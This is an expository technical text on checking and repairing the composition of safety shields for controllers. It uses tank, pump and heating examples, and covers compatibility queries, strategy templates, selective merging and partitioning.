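A designer may receive finished shields from several suppliers and need to know whether they work together. Solving the safety game for the whole system would answer this, but checks that take less computation are often enough. Suppose all the shields are defined on the same model, and each comes with its specification φᵢ, its region Wᵢ inside φᵢ, and its permitted sets σᵢ(s). If the starting state lies in every region, the designer can run the following checks, ordered from least to most computation.

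| Question | If no | If yes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Can a state satisfy every local specification and still be unsafe? | The local specifications imply the global one | The local specifications are too weak |
| 2. Can an action that a shield permits lead out of that shield's region? | Permitted runs stay in every region | That shield cannot keep its region alone |
| 3. Does some state in all the regions lack an action that every shield permits? | The shields are compatible | The composition may block |
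| 4. Can a permitted run reach such a state? | The shields are compatible from this starting state | The composition blocks on some run |
| 5. Does deleting the blocking states and recomputing also delete the starting state? | The repaired composition is safe and never blocks | No controller can satisfy all the specifications, provided the shields are most permissive |

### Specifications and regions

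For question 1, a solver quickly finds a state in which the two machines that share a fuse each draw 9 amperes. This satisfies both local limits, but the total of 18 amperes exceeds the fuse's 15-ampere rating. Lowering both local limits to 7.5 amperes fixes this.

If the specifications fail the test, the designer can repeat it with the regions Wᵢ in place of the sets φᵢ. Permitted runs stay in these regions, which may be smaller than the sets, so it is enough that every state that lies in all the regions is globally safe.

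Question 2 tests the assumption behind the intersection lemma. When agents have separate controls, the solver must also be able to choose the other agents' actions. The masks for uncoupled rooms then fail in the building with k = 1, when room 1 idles at 4 degrees while room 2 heats.

A shield that fails this test may still be safe when combined with the others. The designer can instead check that no joint action permitted by all the masks leads out of the common region. The certified masks for the rooms with k = 2 pass this joint test, although neither room can keep its temperature in range alone.

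### The compatibility query

Question 3 asks a solver for a state s such that

s ∈ W₁ ∩ … ∩ Wₙ and σ₁(s) ∩ … ∩ σₙ(s) = ∅.

If no such state exists and the common region passed the check in question 2, the shields are compatible, because every permitted run stays in the common region and every state there has a shared action. This conclusion holds for runs of any length, unlike the results of the 400-step tests, which missed the conflict between the larger tanks.

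For agents with separate controls, the designer intersects the extended masks with the set of available joint actions. The query then also detects conflicts caused by shared limits, as when a building's power supply cannot heat both rooms at once.

A satisfiability solver needs the query as a formula with true-or-false variables. For the pump and two tanks, two bits x₁x₀ can represent the level of tank X, and two bits y₁y₀ the level of tank Y. A state blocks if, for each pump setting, at least one shield forbids it. Only the X shield ever forbids "on", and it does so when x = 3, which means that both x bits are 1. Only the Y shield ever forbids "off", and it does so when y = 0. The query is therefore

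x₁ ∧ x₀ ∧ ¬y₁ ∧ ¬y₀,

and its only solution is the dead end at (3, 0).

This encoding lists every action, which becomes unwieldy when there are many. Ten agents with three actions each have 59,049 joint actions. A decision diagram avoids the list. It stores a set as a graph that tests one bit at a time and shares identical parts. Kim and Arcak use such diagrams for models of physical systems, and call an input nonblocking if some output satisfies the model's constraints. The same test for shields, with Wᵢ and σᵢ written as true-or-false conditions, is

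Block(s) = W₁(s) ∧ … ∧ Wₙ(s) ∧ ¬∃a [σ₁(s, a) ∧ … ∧ σₙ(s, a)].

To evaluate "there is an action a", the program removes the action bits one at a time. For each bit, it sets the bit to 0 in one copy of the formula and to 1 in another, then joins the two copies with "or". The result describes all the blocking states at once, while a satisfiability solver returns one at a time. Diagrams are often compact, but some sets need very large ones.

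### Blocking states that no run reaches

A state that the query finds may never occur. Suppose a reversible pump moves one unit of liquid between two tanks at every step and cannot stop:

x' = x + a and y' = y − a, where a is −1 or 1.

Neither tank may fall below 0. At x = 0 the first tank's shield permits only action 1, and at y = 0 the second tank's shield permits only action −1. The query therefore finds a conflict at (0, 0), where both tanks are empty. But the pump never changes the total, so a plant that starts with five units cannot reach that state.

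A program can check whether the shields can reach a blocking state, where no action is permitted by all of them. It starts with the initial state and repeatedly adds every state that an action permitted by all the shields might lead to, until it finds a blocking state or no new states. A solver can also search for a path of at most k steps to a blocking state, but finding none doesn't rule out a longer path. For the tanks that share a pump, the solver finds no such path at k = 4 but finds one at k = 5.

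The designer can avoid the exploration by finding an invariant, which is a set I of states such that I contains the starting state, no action that every shield permits leads out of I, and I contains no blocking state. For the reversible pump, the designer can propose the set of states where x + y = 5. Each condition takes a single query to check, and if all three hold, the composition never blocks. A proposed set that fails does not show that the conflict is reachable, because another set might still work.

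### Deleting blocking states

Suppose a system has three states, s0, s1 and s2. In s0, action a leads to s1 and action b leads to s2. The system can loop safely forever in s2. In s1, one shield permits only a and the other permits only b, because each action breaks one of the two rules.

| State | Shield 1 | Shield 2 | Both | After pass 1 | After pass 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | a, b | a, b | a, b | a, b | b |
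| s1 | a | b | none | deleted | deleted |
| s2 | a, b | a, b | a, b | a, b | a, b |

The query returns s1, and exploration shows that a run from s0 can reach it. The first pass of the repair deletes s1. The second removes action a at s0, which leads to s1. State s0 still has action b, so a third pass changes nothing. The remaining composition is sound because it takes the system from s0 to s2 and never blocks.

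Neither original shield needed to forbid a at s0, because each could still enforce its own rule from s1. State s1 was a losing state only when both rules had to hold.

In general, the repair is to run the deletion procedure, starting with only the states that lie in every region and the actions that every shield permits. If every shield is most permissive, the procedure yields the exact winning region for all the rules together and the most permissive shield for that region.

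Stricter shields still give a safe result, but it may be too small because they can block in good states. If it is too small, the designer should try the most permissive shields for the same specifications before giving up.

After each deletion, the program only needs to recheck states with a transition into a deleted state. A local conflict may therefore affect few states, while the conflict between the two tanks that share a pump spreads to all twelve states. If agents have separate controls, the remaining joint actions may not form a rectangle, and the designer still has to choose a rectangle within them for each state.

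Other shields need variants of the same check. Barrier functions require Tan and Dimarogonas's margin calculation, and regional shields must exchange losing states across borders.

### Strategy templates

Designers often add rules after computing the first shields. *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (Anand, Nayak and Schmuck, 2023) reduces the computation needed for such additions by storing restrictions on individual transitions instead of a finished strategy. In the paper's games, the controller and the environment take turns, and each move follows a transition from one state to the next.

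For a safety rule, the template lists the forbidden edges, which are the controller's edges that lead from the winning region to a losing state. It describes the most permissive shield by what that shield forbids. To combine two templates, the program takes the union of their lists, which is equivalent to intersecting the permitted sets. In the three-state example, one list forbids b at s1 and the other forbids a at s1, so their union leaves s1 with no permitted edge.

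The templates also cover goals, such as visiting a charging station again and again. They use two further kinds of restriction:

- A *co-live* edge may occur only finitely often in a run.
- A *live group* is a set of edges. If a run visits the group's starting states infinitely often, it must also use edges in the group infinitely often.

A state has a conflict if all its edges are forbidden or co-live, or if some live group has edges there and all of those are forbidden or co-live. Templates for single objectives never contain conflicts, but combining them can create some. A program can find these conflicts by checking the edges, without solving another game.

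When the method of Anand and colleagues finds a conflict, it adds to every objective the requirement that the run eventually stop visiting the conflicting states. It then recomputes the templates within the states from which every objective can be won. Visiting a conflicting state a few times may be harmless if the conflict only concerns what happens infinitely often. For pure safety rules, however, the controller must never enter a blocking state, so the repair has to delete it.

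The method always returns a valid template, but it can miss solutions. In one example, the first objective forbids visiting state b infinitely often. The second allows the run either to visit b infinitely often or to loop at state a forever. Looping at a satisfies both objectives, but the template for the second includes only the strategies that keep moving towards b, so the combined templates conflict. The method then finds no winning states, although every state is winning. Templates for pure safety rules contain every winning strategy, so they do not have this problem.

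### How often templates conflict

Anand, Nayak and Schmuck tested their tool PeSTel on more than 1,400 games adapted from the SYNTCOMP competition, with randomly generated objectives. It found the full winning region in every game it solved within ten seconds. When the objectives arrived one at a time, PeSTel took 91 milliseconds on average, compared with 208 for GenZiel, a complete solver that starts again after each addition. When all the objectives were known from the start, PeSTel was slower on average (60 milliseconds versus 47), although it was faster in 93% of the games.

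They describe conflicts as rare in practice, but they measured conflict rates by removing a random share of the controller's edges in more than 200 games, as if some actuators had failed. Most games had no conflict even when 30% of the edges were missing, and the conflicts that occurred affected few states. Removing an edge has the same effect as forbidding it, so the test resembles adding a shield that forbids edges at random. Real safety rules forbid actions near dangerous states, where other rules may also leave few options, so these rates may underestimate how often shields conflict.

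Anand, Baier and colleagues counted conflicts between objectives in games where the controller and the environment move at the same time (*Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates*, 2026). They added randomly generated objectives to four games and drew 100 samples for each setting. Combining two objectives of the form "visit this set infinitely often" caused conflicts in up to 36% of samples. The rate rose with the number of objectives and was higher for objectives of the form "eventually stay in this set".

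Four games are too few for a general estimate, and none of the added objectives was a pure safety rule. But the results show that a designer cannot assume compatibility without checking. The paper also proves that a combined template without conflicts wins from every state where each objective can be won separately, so combining the rules loses none of these starting states.

*Quantitative Strategy Templates*, by Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), extends the idea to energy rules, which require a running total such as a battery's charge never to fall below zero. Even if a controller can satisfy each of several energy rules separately from the same states, it can be impossible to satisfy them all together. This happens with the tanks that share a pump, where one total is the free space in tank X and the other is the level of tank Y.

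The same paper combines a rule about a long-run average with a rule that certain states may occur only finitely often. Its method removes conflicting edges and recomputes until none remain. It missed part of the winning region in 68 of 735 tests on 245 game graphs. Failures were more common when the repair took many rounds.

A designer may add a rule while the system is running. *Follow the STARs*, by Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), uses templates to update a shield in this way. The guarantee holds only if the system is in the combined winning region at the time of the update. In the three-state example, a second rule can be added safely while the system is in s0, but not once it has reached s1.

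*Contract-Based Distributed Synthesis in Two-Objective Parity Games* (2023) uses templates in negotiations between two components with separate objectives, and *Strategy Templates for Almost-Sure and Positive Winning of Stochastic Parity Games* (2024) extends them to games with random moves.

### Merging only the shields that conflict

When some shields conflict, the designer can often keep the others unchanged. A program takes a blocking state and removes shields one at a time, as long as the remaining shields still have no action in common there. This leaves a minimal conflicting group, which may have more than two members, as with three shields that permit {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c}. The designer then replaces this group with one shield computed for its combined specification and repeats the compatibility query.

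The query has to run again after each merge because the merged shield permits less than the shields it replaces. In the three-state example, both original shields permit a at s0, but the merged shield permits only b. A third shield that permits only a at s0 therefore shares an action with each original shield but conflicts with the merged one. Each merge reduces the number of shields, so the process ends, at worst with all the shields merged into one.

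Merging only the shields that interact can greatly reduce the number of states. Suppose a plant has ten tanks with four safe levels each, and only two of them share a pump. Merging the shields for those two gives one shield with 16 states, and the other eight shields have 4 each, for a total of 48. A single shield for the whole plant would cover 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 states. This works because the other tanks do not affect the merged pair. If they did, the designer would have to include them in the model or allow for every effect they could have. When no shields exist yet, the designer can use the output dependency graph to help decide which specifications to handle together.

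Malik and Ware describe a similar approach for supervisory control in *On the Computation of Counterexamples in Compositional Nonblocking Verification*. Their program simplifies each component, merges a few, simplifies the result, and repeats this until one small machine remains. Each simplification must preserve *conflict equivalence*, meaning that replacing a component with its simplified version never changes whether a larger system blocks. The final machine therefore blocks exactly when the full system does, although the program never builds that system.

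In supervisory control, a system that loops forever without finishing its task counts as blocked, but a shielded system may loop forever safely. The designer can adapt the test for blocking by adding a "step completed" state after every action and treating it as the finished task. If the shields share no action in some state, the system cannot complete the next step from there and counts as blocked.

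If the small machine blocks, the designer needs a path to the dead end in the original system. Simplification may have merged states or hidden events on that path, so Malik and Ware reconstruct it by undoing the simplifications one at a time. They report that this works on several industrial-scale systems. The path also helps with the repair. In the three-state example, it is the single step from s0 to s1, which the repaired shield must forbid.

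### The cost of the full product

If every component depends on the others, the designer may have to build the full product. For n components with m states each, the product has up to mⁿ states, and the repair may require examining all of them.

Complexity results support asking the questions in this order. The compatibility query is NP-complete, like satisfiability, when the regions and permitted sets are given as formulas and the actions are listed explicitly. Deciding whether a run can reach a blocking state is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Solving the safety game is complete for exponential time, so provably no method can solve all such games in polynomial time.

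This is a statement about the worst case. Decision diagrams, invariants and selective merging can still make particular systems manageable.

### Shields built on different models

All these checks apply to a model, and suppliers may have used different models. Suppose one shield sorts the level of a tank into the ranges 0–2 and 2–4, and another uses 0–1, 1–3 and 3–4. Of the six pairs of ranges, four overlap, and the designer can compare the shields on those. Checking the other two pairs might produce a false conflict, because no level lies in both ranges.

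The comparison is sound if each supplier's model includes everything the real system might do. Each shield then keeps its own region closed in the real system, so the lemma on intersection applies there. Actions must also mean the same thing in both models, and steps must have the same length.

In a related result, Kim and Arcak prove that combining the models of connected parts gives a model that covers the combined system, provided three conditions hold. Each part's model must reject every input that the real part cannot handle and include every outcome that the real part might produce. Connected parts must use the same ranges for the variables they share. No part may depend on its own output within a single step.

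A model composed from component models may be less precise than a model built in one piece. For example, multiplying a number by 3 and then dividing by 3 gives back the same number, but rounding in between makes several results possible. These extra outcomes can make a shield forbid more actions than necessary or leave it with no allowed action.

A model can also be too simple to include an important failure. *Composing Safe Systems* (Rushby, 2011) analyses a common safety device in which two identical processors perform the same calculation and a checker compares their results. Rushby left the calculation unspecified, and the solver found an unexpected failure. If the wiring sends a different wrong input to each processor, both may produce the same wrong output, and the checker detects no error. A model in which the processors add 1 would have missed this failure, because different inputs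 would always give different outputs. Comparing the inputs as well as the outputs removes the problem.

### Timing and shared resources

The safety game assumes that every shield receives the current state and responds before the next step. Suppose the sensor in tank X reports the level one step late. The tank is at level 3, but the shield reads 2 and lets the pump run, so the tank overflows. The compatibility query cannot detect this overflow because the model has no delay. The designer has to add the delay to the model, for example by including the last reading and the pump setting since then in the state.

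Components may also affect each other in ways that no model includes. Two shields that passed every check may run on the same processor, where a long calculation by one makes the other respond too late.

Rushby divides unexpected interactions between components into those that use an unanticipated pathway and those that involve unexpected behaviour along a known pathway. Checks on shields concern known pathways. To block unanticipated pathways, aircraft designers use *partitioning*, which protects programs that share computers and networks from one another as if each had its own.

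On a network, a faulty component might transmit constantly and block the others, so additional components control when and how often each one may transmit. On a processor, a faulty program might overwrite another's memory or use all the computing time. A small, carefully verified layer of software called a separation kernel prevents both.

When engineers add new components, partitioning preserves what they have already established about the existing ones. On its own, it can only guarantee that information does not flow where it should not. Most safety properties depend on what several components do together, so the designer still has to check the intended interactions. Rushby notes that this is why the US aviation regulator certifies only complete aircraft and engines.

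Partitioning also covers only the resources it was designed to separate. The two machines on the shared fuse could run their shields on completely isolated processors and still draw too much current together.
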